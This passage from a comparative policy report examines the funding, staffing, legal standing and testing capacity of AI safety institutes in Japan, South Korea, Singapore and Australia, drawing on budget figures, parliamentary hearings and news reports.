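The institute had not yet missed a deadline, because the Cabinet Office roadmap has it build an evaluation environment before carrying out evaluations, which include tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the roadmap, the institute is to start with new products from companies that have signed cooperation agreements with it, then move from language models to agents and robots. Its agreement with Anthropic could therefore help with testing, but only if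 Anthropic gives it access and the institute has engineers ready to use that access.

In June, the government published a draft revision of the six-month-old Basic Plan that would increase cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers on risks such as misuse, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The government drafted it with Mythos and similar models in mind. Closer cooperation could give the institute test results and methods that would take it years to produce alone, although its staff would still need enough experience to judge them.

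The fiscal 2027 budget will be the best test of whether the expansion lasts. Ministries requested a record total of about 143 trillion yen in August, according to Japan Today's *Japan FY2027 budget requests to hit new high of about ¥143 tril*, but that figure does not show whether they requested a regular grant for the institute. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the government's economic and fiscal council discussed in late October how to end the reliance on supplementary budgets. This could give the institute a regular grant that pays for permanent engineers, or it could remove the institute's largest source of money without replacing it.

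New legal duties for AI developers may soon give the institute more to examine. On 18 November a Cabinet Office working group presented an outline for revising the AI law, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). Providers of highly capable AI that others could misuse for cyber attacks, or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism, would have to take safety measures and report to the government. The rules would also apply to foreign companies, with penalties for failing to report or disobeying orders. If the outline becomes law, the government will need people who can test whether the reports are accurate.

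## South Korea: an institute staffed from a state electronics laboratory

South Korea's institute already runs AI models to check whether they could help someone hack a network or obtain dangerous biological information, which Japan's institute is preparing to do. Only six people do this work, and the institute's budget for 2026 is 8.9 billion won, or about $6 million.

### One unit of a laboratory with 2,700 employees

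President Yoon Suk-yeol promised an AI safety institute at the Seoul summit of May 2024. His science minister announced that it would be part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded non-profit laboratory. A profile by the trade fair MWC Barcelona, *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*, lists about 2,700 staff at the end of 2023, including about 1,900 researchers, and a research budget of $560 million. The AI safety institute's budget is about 1 percent of ETRI's research budget.

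ETRI lists the institute as a unit alongside its laboratories for subjects such as AI computing, telecommunications and the metaverse. ETRI has separate divisions for planning and administration, and the institute presumably relies on them for contracts and payroll, which helps a small institute. Japan, by comparison, planned to borrow three officials for such tasks.

The science ministry settled the structure in October 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute would have three research divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology. Its offices would be in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul, rather than at ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon. It would define and evaluate AI risks, study policy, build partnerships at home and abroad, and develop technology against risks such as deepfakes.

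The institute opened on 27 November 2024 with a staff of eight. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reports that 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed an agreement at the ceremony to work with it on policy research, evaluation and technology. The newspaper's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director*, published the same day, described the institute as short of staff and contrasted it with its British counterpart, which then had about 130 people.

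Kim Myung-joo, the director, told reporters that day that the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and would help Korean AI companies expand abroad. This role does not explain why it is smaller than Britain's institute, which is not a regulator either, although a body that advises companies can be smaller than one that polices them. How many staff the Korean institute needs depends mostly on how much testing it takes on.

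### Plans for 30 people, and six who test models

Under the October plan, ten ETRI employees and some secondees from other institutions would run the institute at first, and it would add about 20 people after 2025. When the institute opened, ETRI had supplied eight people, and the target was 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually.

Since the institute is part of ETRI, those first eight stayed with the same employer, and ETRI can presumably move them back. Growing from eight staff to 18 in about five weeks would have left little time to advertise jobs and interview applicants, so some of the next ten probably had to come from ETRI or other public bodies. The remaining 12 or so were more likely to be outside recruits. The October plan implied that about two thirds of the staff would eventually be recruits rather than transfers, but that share would be lower if transfers filled many of the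 posts due by January.

It is unclear how close the institute came to having 30 staff. In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a National Assembly member from the governing Democratic Party, released data he had obtained from the science ministry and the institute. Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* that the evaluation office had seven people, six of whom tested models and one of whom dealt with law and standards. If the policy and technology divisions were each the same size as the evaluation office, the institute would have about 21 people and a director, well short of 30. But the divisions may differ in size, and the reported data do not show how many of the six testers came from ETRI.

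The comparisons with other countries make the Korean figure look even worse than it is. Lee's office compared the six with 34 people in the United States, 31 in Japan and about 200 in Britain. At a parliamentary hearing on 20 October, according to Jung (2026), in *[2026 국감] '더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*, Lee again cited Britain's 200 and called for more staff at the Korean institute. But the British and Japanese figures count all staff, including managers, policy analysts and, in Japan, people who also hold other posts. The nearest British equivalent to the six is the institute's technical staff of more than 100, some of whom also do research other than testing. Japan's institute had listed no frontier evaluation of its own by July 2026, so South Korea's six may well do more testing than Japan's 31.

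Six people is still very few to test whether a model could assist a cyber attack, whether it gives out hazardous biological information, and whether users can get around its safeguards. An even split would put two people on each subject, and if one of the biology testers left, the other would have no colleague in the field to check the results. The British team of May 2024, which covered these subjects and autonomous action, had about five times as many people.

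### ETRI's pay rules

The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* page sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. The institute wants people with experience in testing language models, getting around their safeguards and red teaming, but also welcomes people who know safety-critical software, nuclear systems or health care. This is a sensible mix for a small institute, since people with experience of attacking language models are harder to hire, and an engineer from the nuclear industry may know more about proving a system safe than most AI specialists do.

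ETRI can pay more than a ministry could. In mid-2024 the government allowed state-funded laboratories to spend royalties from their technology on personnel, which in effect removed the cap on researchers' salaries. ETRI gained the most from the change. It had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. That is about 34 billion won a year, almost four times the AI safety institute's budget for 2026. ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, named an AI executive at the internet company Naver as a possible director, apparently with the new freedom over pay in mind.

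However, the royalties belong to ETRI as a whole. Its other laboratories presumably earned nearly all of them and have their own researchers to keep. An AI safety institute that gives away its research will bring in little royalty income. To offer a very high salary, it may have to persuade ETRI's management to spend money that another laboratory earned.

The institute may have avoided the hiring problems that the science ministry had in 2026, when it tried to recruit 26 AI specialists as civil servants for a new team that builds public AI services. Seo (2026) reports in *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"* that eleven passed the selection, four of them withdrew, and the ministry expected to appoint only seven. For 23 of the 26 posts, the normal pay limit was below 100 million won a year. Korean AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned 107 million won on average in early 2025, and some at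 large companies earn about 200 million won with bonuses.

Lee thinks the institute's place within ETRI makes it harder to hire specialists and to evaluate AI independently. He wants the law to give it its own budget and control over its own personnel. The case for independence is fairly strong, because ETRI has two AI laboratories of its own and the institute could one day have to judge a system that its host built. With its own budget, the institute could also decide whether to hire another tester or fund another research project without asking ETRI. But the effect on hiring would depend on what kind of body it became. It could probably keep the looser pay rules as a separate state-funded laboratory, but as a government office on civil-service pay it could run into the same trouble as the ministry's new team. Neither change would increase the budget by itself.

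### 8.9 billion won in 2026

In October 2025 the director said that the institute would use sharply increased funding in 2026 to expand its testing capacity, according to *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025). He also planned closer partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, an American company. The 2026 budget was 8.9 billion won, according to the data that Lee released. If the increase was as sharp as the director said, the 2025 budget must have been well below this.

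It is harder to tell how much of the budget pays for testing. If a tester costs the institute 200 million won a year, about what the best-paid AI staff at large Korean companies earn, six testers would cost 1.2 billion won, or 13 percent of the budget. Thirty would cost 6 billion and leave 2.9 billion for computers and everything else. The institute could therefore probably afford more than six, unless it had already committed most of the money to deepfake research, policy work or outside contracts. It may not have more testers because ETRI did not approve more posts or because it could not find suitable people. The budget may also exclude the salaries of staff who transferred from ETRI, which would leave room for even more testers.

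Lee's office compared South Korea's 8.9 billion won with about 122 billion won for the British institute, 23 billion for the American one and more than 80 billion for Japan's. The British figure matches the £66 million that the institute reports. The Japanese figure is the one-off supplementary budget, part of which goes to another laboratory. The American figure is about $16 million, well above the $10 million a year that ABC News reported. South Korea has the smallest budget of the four on any of these figures, but the gap with the United States could be much narrower than Lee's office suggested.

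The South Korean government set aside a record 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) for AI in 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The institute receives about one won in every 1,100 of this. Most of the rest goes to things that cost far more than testing, such as computing centres. Transferring 0.1 percent of the total to the institute would more than double its budget.

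The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It gave the science ministry's AI programme 9.4 trillion won, the amount the government proposed in September, as Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*, reported. In the September proposal, this was 84 percent more than in 2026 and made up 57 percent of all government spending on AI, according to Seo (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. These totals do not show the institute's share. Lee Ju-hee, another member of the governing party, obtained a narrower figure, the ministry's planned spending on AI safety and trust, which Park (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, put at 27.4 billion won.

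| Budget | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All government AI spending | ₩9.9 trillion | about ₩16.5 trillion |
| Science ministry, AI | about ₩5.1 trillion | ₩9.4 trillion |
| Science ministry, AI safety and trust | about ₩20 billion | ₩27.4 billion (proposed) |
| AI safety institute | ₩8.9 billion | not shown separately |

The figures marked "about" follow from the reported percentages. The 27.4 billion won covers safety evaluation, red teaming, measures against deepfakes, and assessments of AI's ethical and social effects, and other bodies will receive some of it. The total is 36 percent more than in 2026. If the institute's budget grew at the same rate, it would reach about 12 billion won. The increase would pay for perhaps 15 more testers at 200 million won each, but not for the extra computing they would need.

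Lee Ju-hee pointed out that for every won on safety and trust, the ministry planned to spend 224 won on AI performance and infrastructure, up from 36 in 2024. Much of this gap comes from a single 3.85 trillion won purchase of advanced chips, but the ratio would still be about 84 to one without it. The ministry promised to announce safety measures in December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타* (2026), so the institute may yet receive more than budgeted.

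### What the AI Basic Act changed

South Korea is unusual among the five countries in having a general AI law that provides for its institute. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the OECD's AI policy navigator, the Act provides for an AI safety institute, a national AI committee and a master plan. It also imposes duties of transparency, safety and accountability on suppliers of high-risk and generative AI. A later government would find it harder to drop this institute than one that exists only because a minister announced it.

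The Act gives the institute limited power. Lee Jeong-heon's call to amend it shows that the institute still lacks legal independence, its own guaranteed budget and control over hiring. The director said in November 2026 that the institute cannot approve or stop the release of a model. It assesses the risks, and companies and the government decide how to respond. It also cannot count on seeing a model before release. The director told Kim Dong-won (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something. He wants to secure access through diplomacy and new rules.

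The institute's funding rose in 2026, the year the Act took effect, but the government had already planned the increase and the institute was expanding anyway. Even so, it had only six testers nine months into the year. The shortage was plainer at the National Information Society Agency, whose duties under the new rules cover "high-impact" AI, which includes uses such as hiring, lending and health care. Choi (2026), in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직*, reported that all eight of the agency's staff on this work also held other posts, and that its plan put the work at about 30 percent. If that means 30 percent of each person's time, the eight add up to 2.4 full-time staff. The agency's head told lawmakers that he would consider adding more.

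### What the institute has tested

The largest evaluation that the institute's director listed in November 2026 covered the safety of models from a government AI project. Under the project, the government pays Korean companies to develop advanced general-purpose models and drops the weaker competitors in stages. It started with five companies, and the ministry expects to hold a third assessment in early 2027. The institute also took part in assessments at the internet company Kakao and at the National Assembly before they deployed AI systems, and it studied the safety of AI agents with a Singaporean institution.

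These were real tests of systems that many Koreans may use, but they left out the American frontier models, which are more capable and also used in Korea. The institute probably had easier access to the project's models because the government was paying for their development. This arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because the science ministry wants the project to produce one of the world's ten best models and also set up the institute that checks their safety. If the testers found a serious problem late in the competition, they would be giving bad news to the ministry responsible for both. There is no sign that the ministry has interfered, but outsiders could trust the results more easily if they were published in full.

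Testing Korean systems also has a technical justification. The director pointed out that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean. For example, a model trained to refuse requests for a dangerous recipe in English might comply when asked in Korean. American and British testers may never try this, so a small team that knows Korean can find problems that a much larger foreign team would miss, even in a model that others have already tested.

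The Korean team could also test open-weight models, as its American counterpart did in July 2026 when it tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, for cyber attacks, biological risk and weak safeguards. The Korean team works on these subjects, but it would need enough computing power to run such a model.

The institute has five servers with specialised AI chips, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office said these servers could not adequately test models with trillions of parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A common type of server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so one copy of the model would need two servers. If the institute's servers are of this type, it could run only two copies at once, which would make long, repeated tests slow.

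The government could solve much of this problem at little cost. The 2027 budget includes 3.85 trillion won for about 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips. One percent of them would be about 100 chips, compared with about 40 much less powerful chips in five servers of the common type. British testers have priority access to national computing facilities. A similar rule in South Korea would help the institute more than a modest budget increase, although six people could make only limited use of the extra machines.

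Other parts of ETRI also do AI safety work that is separate from the institute's. In November 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted a standard for testing the data, models and bias of AI systems, which ETRI presents as a Korean first in AI safety. A researcher in ETRI's standards section proposed the standard and edited it with a British specialist over more than five years, so the work began long before the institute existed. Funding came through medical device projects supported by the food and drug ministry. The same researcher is now editing a standard for red teaming, due in December 2027. The institute's testers may find both standards useful, but neither is evidence of the testers' own abilities.

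The institute's duties are growing faster than its known testing staff. On 12 November 2026 it and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangers in AI systems. The institute has to verify the reports before it uses them or passes them to companies. It also plans to open a website, possibly in early 2027, where anyone can report harm from AI. The institute will give people advice or refer them to the right agency. The volunteers and the website could reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but if the six testers have to check the reports, they will have less time to evaluate models.

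The director wants specialist companies to do some of the testing, because checking whether a model helps someone make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from checking whether it encourages addiction in teenagers. The institute would help these companies reach an international standard. He has also asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, with computers and evaluation tools that Korean companies could share. Relying on specialist companies would move the institute towards a hub-and-spoke pattern, in which much of the testing depends on companies that may want the developers' business. The institute would then need staff experienced enough to spot weak tests run by others.

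## Singapore: a university centre given a second title and an existing grant

Singapore gave an existing research centre a second title, whereas South Korea added a new unit to a state laboratory. On 22 May 2024, in the week of the Seoul summit, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency responsible for Singapore's digital industries, made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) the country's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre already had a director, researchers and a grant of S$50 million. In November 2026 its website still listed that grant and no other funding.

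### IMDA handles policy, the centre does research

The institute is in practice a partnership between the university centre and IMDA. The institute's *About Us* page describes IMDA as its "overall government agency". IMDA develops policy and deals with foreign institutes, and it shares the technical work with the centre. A test or tool credited to the institute may therefore be the work of university researchers, IMDA officials or both.

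The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which oversees IMDA, also acts for the institute. It signed the arrangement under which the institute cooperates with the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024).

Other research groups also contribute. The university's *About us* page for the Singapore AI Safety Institute lists six relevant projects: three at NTU, two at the government research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore. One develops ways to find and repair unfair behaviour in AI systems. Another aims to reduce false statements by generative AI. A third, on checking computations when some participants are malicious, is only loosely related to AI safety. The centre may be paying for some of these projects, since its tasks include awarding grants to other institutions.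 This work resembles a hub and spoke, although the centre also has its own researchers.

### S$50 million for five years of work on digital trust

The government promised the money on 14 July 2021, almost three years before the designation. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which manages government research funding, were to invest S$50 million over five years in "digital trust", according to IMDA's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years* (2021). The money was for protecting privacy when organisations analyse data, verifying digital identities, and testing whether digital technologies are safe.

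In June 2022 the government announced that NTU would host the new centre. Both announcements mention S$50 million, but EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* shows that this is the same money. The five-year funding began on 1 October 2022, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* page, so it should end on 30 September 2027.

Some of the money goes to people outside the centre. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) lists four tasks for the centre: supporting research at universities and institutes, helping companies turn research into products, running a test environment for data-sharing technology, and training 100 researchers.

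Spread evenly, the grant provides S$10 million a year for all of this, or about US$7.8 million at the rate of S$1.28 to the US dollar used in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026). The centre does not publish the share that goes to AI safety, but its research areas and staffing allow rough guesses. A job notice, NTU's *Principal Research Engineer (Trust Technologies)*, lists AI safety as one of the centre's three main areas, beside privacy-preserving AI and digital identity. The centre itself divides its research into four areas, only one of which covers evaluating whether AI and other digital products are trustworthy. About six of the 30 staff on its website work on AI safety or red teaming.

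| If AI safety's share matched | Share | Per year | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of three areas in the job notice | 33% | S$3.3 million | $2.6 million |
| one of four research areas | 25% | S$2.5 million | $2.0 million |
| six of 30 staff | 20% | S$2.0 million | $1.6 million |

The true share could be outside this range, especially if the centre moved money towards AI safety after 2024. The guesses exclude what IMDA spends on its own staff and tools. Even the highest guess is less than half of the roughly $6 million that South Korea's institute received for 2026.

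Some reports get the S$50 million wrong. Digital Watch's *NTU to set up US$50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* gives it in US dollars, which overstates it by 28 percent. The mistake is easy to make because Singaporean officials often write just "$50 million", and because the government made a separate pledge of US$50 million for AI manpower in 2022. That pledge helped expand an apprenticeship programme, as MDDI (2026) told Parliament.

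The grant period for the S$50 million began nearly 20 months before the centre was designated the AI safety institute, so it is also wrong to describe the money as a grant to the institute. The institute's own website makes this mistake easy by quoting the figure in its description of the centre. If the centre had spent the money evenly, about S$34 million was left at the designation, and this also had to fund its privacy and identity research.

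### The S$1 billion research plan, and the end of the grant in 2027

The most likely source of new money is a national plan the government announced in January 2026. It provides more than S$1 billion for public AI research from 2025 to 2030, according to MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026). Responsible AI is one of four priorities for basic research, but the announcement does not mention the institute.

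Part of the money will create new research centres at public institutions. Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* that there will be few of them, each with a large budget. Their work on responsible AI will include guarding against malicious use. NTU could win such a centre and build it around its existing researchers. If another university won it, Singapore's best-funded research on AI misuse might take place outside its AI safety institute.

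The public may never learn what share of the S$1 billion the institute receives. When a member of parliament asked how the ministry would divide the money between basic research, applied research and talent, MDDI (2026) replied that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations", and said this lets the government respond to new opportunities. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it means outsiders cannot check whether AI safety's share is growing.

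Researchers can also apply for smaller grants. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* offered up to S$1.2 million per project, including overheads, for up to three years. One of its four themes was the control of AI agents, including their alignment and safety. Universities and research institutes across Singapore could apply, so the institute had no special claim to the money. A full grant spread over three years would provide S$400,000 a year, a substantial addition to an AI safety budget of perhaps S$2 million or S$3 million.

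The centre will need a new grant, or an extension, by October 2027. University researchers often work on fixed-term contracts, so some may start looking for other jobs well before then. The government will probably renew the funding in some form. Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs the AI institute at the National University of Singapore, credits IMDA with ensuring long-term support for AI safety research in Singapore. Letting the grant lapse would also be embarrassing for Singapore, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which grew out of an annual forum that IMDA started, calls for faster public and private investment in safety research.

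### About 30 people, six of them in AI safety or red teaming

Neither IMDA nor the centre publishes a headcount for the institute. The Digital Trust Centre's *Our People* page names 30 people below the directors. Five list AI safety among their research interests, and a sixth lists red teaming and the safety of AI agents. Seven list blockchain or decentralised finance. Most of the others work on subjects such as privacy, encryption and network security, and at least four have mainly administrative or partnership roles.

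Six is a rough count of the AI safety staff. One of the six lists AI safety sixth among seven interests, and some colleagues who study language models may help with tests without describing themselves as safety researchers. The page is partly out of date, because it still names a former IMDA chief executive as co-chair of the steering committee.

The centre and the institute are the same organisation, so any of its staff can use both titles. Asia Tech x Singapore's conference profile *Dr. Chi Chi Hung* describes a senior scientist as a member of both, although the scientist's listed interests are data science, privacy and cloud computing. A count of everyone who can use the institute's title would therefore include blockchain engineers and the person who runs the website. The target of training 100 researchers doesn't indicate the number of staff either.

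The centre's leaders also hold other posts, as Japan's do. The executive director, Lam Kwok Yan, is a professor and an associate vice president of NTU, and heads another research centre, on privacy. The co-director, Wang Huaxiong, is deputy director of the privacy centre. Neither can work on AI safety full time. The number of IMDA officials who work on the institute's policy and testing is unknown, but they may well outnumber the six researchers.

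The centre has advertised for a research fellow in testing models that handle several kinds of media, according to NTU's *Research Fellow*. The job also requires publishing in leading conferences and journals. This requirement attracts good researchers, but academic careers reward new methods more than the repeated, careful testing of each new model.

### IMDA's tools and other people's tests

IMDA built Singapore's best-known testing tools, including AI Verify, which it developed with the Personal Data Protection Commission. Companies use AI Verify to check AI systems for qualities such as fairness and robustness. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes it as a way for the owners of AI systems to demonstrate responsible use. AI Verify launched in 2022, two years before the institute was designated.

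One of IMDA's divisions developed Project Moonshot, an open-source tool that tests language models with standard sets of questions and automated red teaming, according to IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026). In a project with a Singaporean university and Amazon Web Services, Moonshot showed that an AI tutor would answer questions outside its subject, as when a mathematics tutor explains science. Finding such faults helps a school decide whether to use the product, but it is far simpler than frontier testing.

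The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Our Work* page calls both tools "our testing tools" and lists improving them among the institute's activities. This is fair only if IMDA counts as part of the institute.

The same question arises with the red teaming challenge. The institute says it has run such challenges with partners in the region to build their testing skills. IMDA produced the February 2025 challenge report with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, according to Resaro's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*. That month IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, also started a pilot that paired testing companies with businesses using generative AI. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that one aim was to develop a market for independent testing.

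IMDA took this further in October 2026 with a kit for testing AI agents. It covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses and whether it stays within its permissions. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that IMDA consulted the institute, along with government agencies and more than 20 companies. IMDA also announced the first five companies accredited as AI testers, including PwC Singapore. If private companies test most commercial products, the government needs far fewer testers of its own.

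The centre's clearest contribution is research. Its topics include using one language model to attack another, making models forget harmful material, and marking AI-generated content so that others can trace it. It also studies whether people become emotionally dependent on AI or leave too much of their thinking to it. It works with foreign institutes to test how models behave in different languages and as agents.

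Singapore has no assured access to unreleased frontier models. In October 2026, MDDI signed a memorandum with Anthropic on technical exchanges about evaluating Anthropic's models. But Koh reported that Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy said the same day that Singapore gets no priority access before release. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that IMDA had agreed with Microsoft in June to explore ways to reach frontier models for testing. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but this does not entitle it to share them with a foreign government before release.

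In July, a member of parliament asked how Singapore would keep its access after a US order barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. MDDI (2026) answered that most users in industry, government and research could manage with the models already available, and that Singapore should be realistic about the rest. Even if that is true of most users, an AI safety institute needs access to the latest models to assess the newest risks.

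### Working researchers, or an announcement without new money?

The designation immediately gave Singapore an institute with working researchers, whereas South Korea's institute still had only six testers almost two years after it opened. Singapore did not have to find offices, write contracts or recruit a director, and within nine months it had published a joint report with Japan on testing language models. The host was also a sensible choice because the grant had covered testing and assurance since 2021.

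The government could also announce an institute without new funding, because it met the expectation set in Seoul with a grant it had promised years earlier for broader purposes. Any extra money the centre spent on AI safety from that grant had to come from its other work, and IMDA would probably have kept developing its testing tools anyway.

On money, the sceptical account fits the evidence better. It is harder to judge whether the designation led to more research, because the centre may have reassigned people to AI safety without publishing the change. In September 2026 the digital minister, Josephine Teo, wrote that Singapore needed to strengthen its technical ability to evaluate advanced models (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). A team of about six can look for failures in Malay or Tamil, as South Korea's testers can in Korean, but it could not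 also examine every major release for dangerous capabilities, even if developers cooperated fully.

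## Australia: A$29.9 million over four years inside the industry department

Australia provided A$29.9 million (about US$22 million) in new money over four years to build its institute from nothing, whereas Singapore already had researchers and a grant before it had an institute. The Australian institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and began work around the middle of 2026. By November, the government wanted it to carry out the independent checks that frontier AI companies would have to accept by law, a much bigger job than the government had budgeted for.

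### Two years from the Seoul summit to the first tests

Australia signed the Seoul statement in May 2024. Ministers have since described this as a promise to set up an institute, but the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university centre in Sydney, describes it as a commitment to join the international network. Australia was a founding member and relied on outside researchers, such as the Sydney non-profit Gradient Institute, for its first joint tests.

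The government announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025 (the department's job notice for the head gives the date as 24 November). At the press conference, Tim Ayres, the industry and science minister, said the institute would "test and monitor" AI models, be running early in 2026 and "be funded to do its job properly" (Ayres, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). He would not give a sum because the government was saving that for its mid-year budget update.

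The press release *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton) lists the institute's tasks as evaluating emerging AI capabilities, carrying out technical assessments, publishing research and advising the government where laws need updating. According to the release, the institute would also have the capability to ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law. According to the job notice, however, it "is not a regulator, and it is not a statutory body".

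The institute replaced an AI advisory body that the government had announced in 2024 to develop mandatory guardrails, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*. For the next year, Australia therefore had a body to study AI risks but no plan for a general AI law.

The institute took longer to set up than Ayres had expected. In April 2026 the department was still holding information sessions about it for unions, industry groups and charities. In May, Australia signed cooperation agreements with the British and Canadian institutes, and the department's overview of the British agreement describes Australia's institute as "currently being established". On 7 July the assistant minister for the digital economy, Andrew Charlton, told a conference in Sydney that the institute had begun testing frontier models in its first month of operations. This suggests it opened around June, two years after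 the Seoul summit.

### A$3.5 million, then about A$8.8 million a year

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *2025–2026 Additional Estimates*, a table that officials prepared for the Senate, puts the institute's funding at A$29.8 million over four years. It lists the institute separately among the measures in the mid-year update, so the money was apparently new and reserved for the institute. The table does not divide the total by year, but the Senate later heard that A$3.5 million was for the 2025–26 financial year (July to June).

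| Financial year | Funding |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | A$3.5 million |
| 2026–27 to 2028–29 | A$26.4 million, or an average of A$8.8 million a year |
| Four-year total | A$29.9 million |
| From 2029–30 | A$7.9 million a year, with no end date |

The three-year figure is the total minus the first year's amount. The actual yearly amounts may rise or fall within those three years.

Sources give different totals. The difference between A$29.8 million and A$29.9 million is probably due to rounding, since yearly amounts rounded separately can add up to slightly more than the exact total. Some sources round the total up to A$30 million. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) gives A$29.4 million, which rounding cannot explain. That figure may be a mistake, but it is lower by little more than A$100,000 a year.

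The first year's money had to cover little more than setup costs, because the institute's head started only weeks before the financial year ended. The full-year average is about US$6.5 million, slightly more than South Korea's institute received for 2026. The same update gave a paper mill at Boyer, Tasmania, A$24 million over three years.

The funding's most useful feature is that it continues after the fourth year, whereas Japan's one-off sum and Singapore's grant both run out in 2027. The department can therefore offer an engineer a permanent job and expect to be able to pay for it. But Parliament appropriates a department's running costs one year at a time, so the later figures are plans that any budget can change. The ongoing annual amount is also about 10 percent below the average for the three years before it, and inflation will reduce its value further.

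### One branch, with no published headcount

The job notice for the institute's general manager shows that the government saw the institute as a branch of the department. The post is in the lowest of the three bands of the senior executive service, the usual level for a branch head. The branch was to combine technical AI safety experts with teams for policy, coordination and engagement. Because the institute has no statute of its own, a later minister could merge it with another branch without asking parliament, which would be harder with South Korea's institute.

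The department wanted a general manager who understood how to test frontier models and could also work with ministers, regulators and the intelligence agencies, a combination few people have. According to Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*, it apparently also recruited a head of AI safety research and testing, so the general manager would not have to lead the technical work alone.

Kate Conroy, a philosopher, became head of the institute in May 2026. She had led work on AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, where she is also a reservist. Paul Salmon, a professor whom Charlton described as a leading international expert, was to join in July to lead safety science research. The team also includes people who have worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Google DeepMind, Charlton said in the 7 July speech *AI Safety Forum*. They may be the new institute's most valuable staff,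 because they have seen how an experienced team plans a test and what tends to go wrong.

Ayres told the Senate in June that the institute was still recruiting. The government has not said how many people work there, or how many are technical staff or on loan. As a rough guess, the budget would support 15 to 20 people. Britain's institute has £66 million a year and about 200 staff, which comes to £330,000 (about A$600,000) per person, including research grants and computing. At the same rate, A$8.8 million would support about 15 people. If Australia's institute spent two thirds of its budget on staff, at A$300,000 each with overheads, it would have about 20.

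With 15 to 20 people, including policy, coordination and engagement teams, the institute might have seven to ten technical staff. That would be slightly more than the six testers in South Korea. The number could be higher if the department's other branches handle some of the policy work, or if CSIRO, the national science agency, lends researchers.

### David Pocock and Tim Ayres in the Senate

The budget got its first public examination at a Senate Economics Legislation Committee hearing on 2 June 2026. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked why the institute would receive so much less than its counterparts in Britain and Canada. Dudley-Nicholson, who reported the exchange, put the British budget at A$120 million a year and the Canadian one at A$50 million over five years. Pocock also asked why the government had not publicly announced Conroy's appointment, and said it was "really out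 of step with most Australians when it comes to AI".

Britain's institute will receive about 14 times as much as Australia's in a full year. Canada's funding is much closer to Australia's than the totals suggest. Its A$50 million over five years is A$10 million a year, only A$1.2 million more than Australia's average from 2026–27, and Canada has a larger population and economy. Pocock's criticism is therefore strong only if Australia wants an institute that matches Britain's rather than one like Canada's.

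Ayres called the funding a "substantial investment" and said the government was setting up the institute much like the British and Canadian ones, inside the relevant department. The comparison is accurate for the institute's structure, but Pocock had asked about money. The minister's main answer was that the institute would grow: "This capability will evolve over time and it will meet the challenges". Its staff will no doubt become more skilled, but the budget published so far has only one big increase, between the first and second years, when the institute moves from setup to full operation. Growing much larger after that would take a new budget decision.

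The total was the same at the hearing as in the mid-year update, so the May 2026 budget had apparently added nothing.

### The case for A$100 million a year

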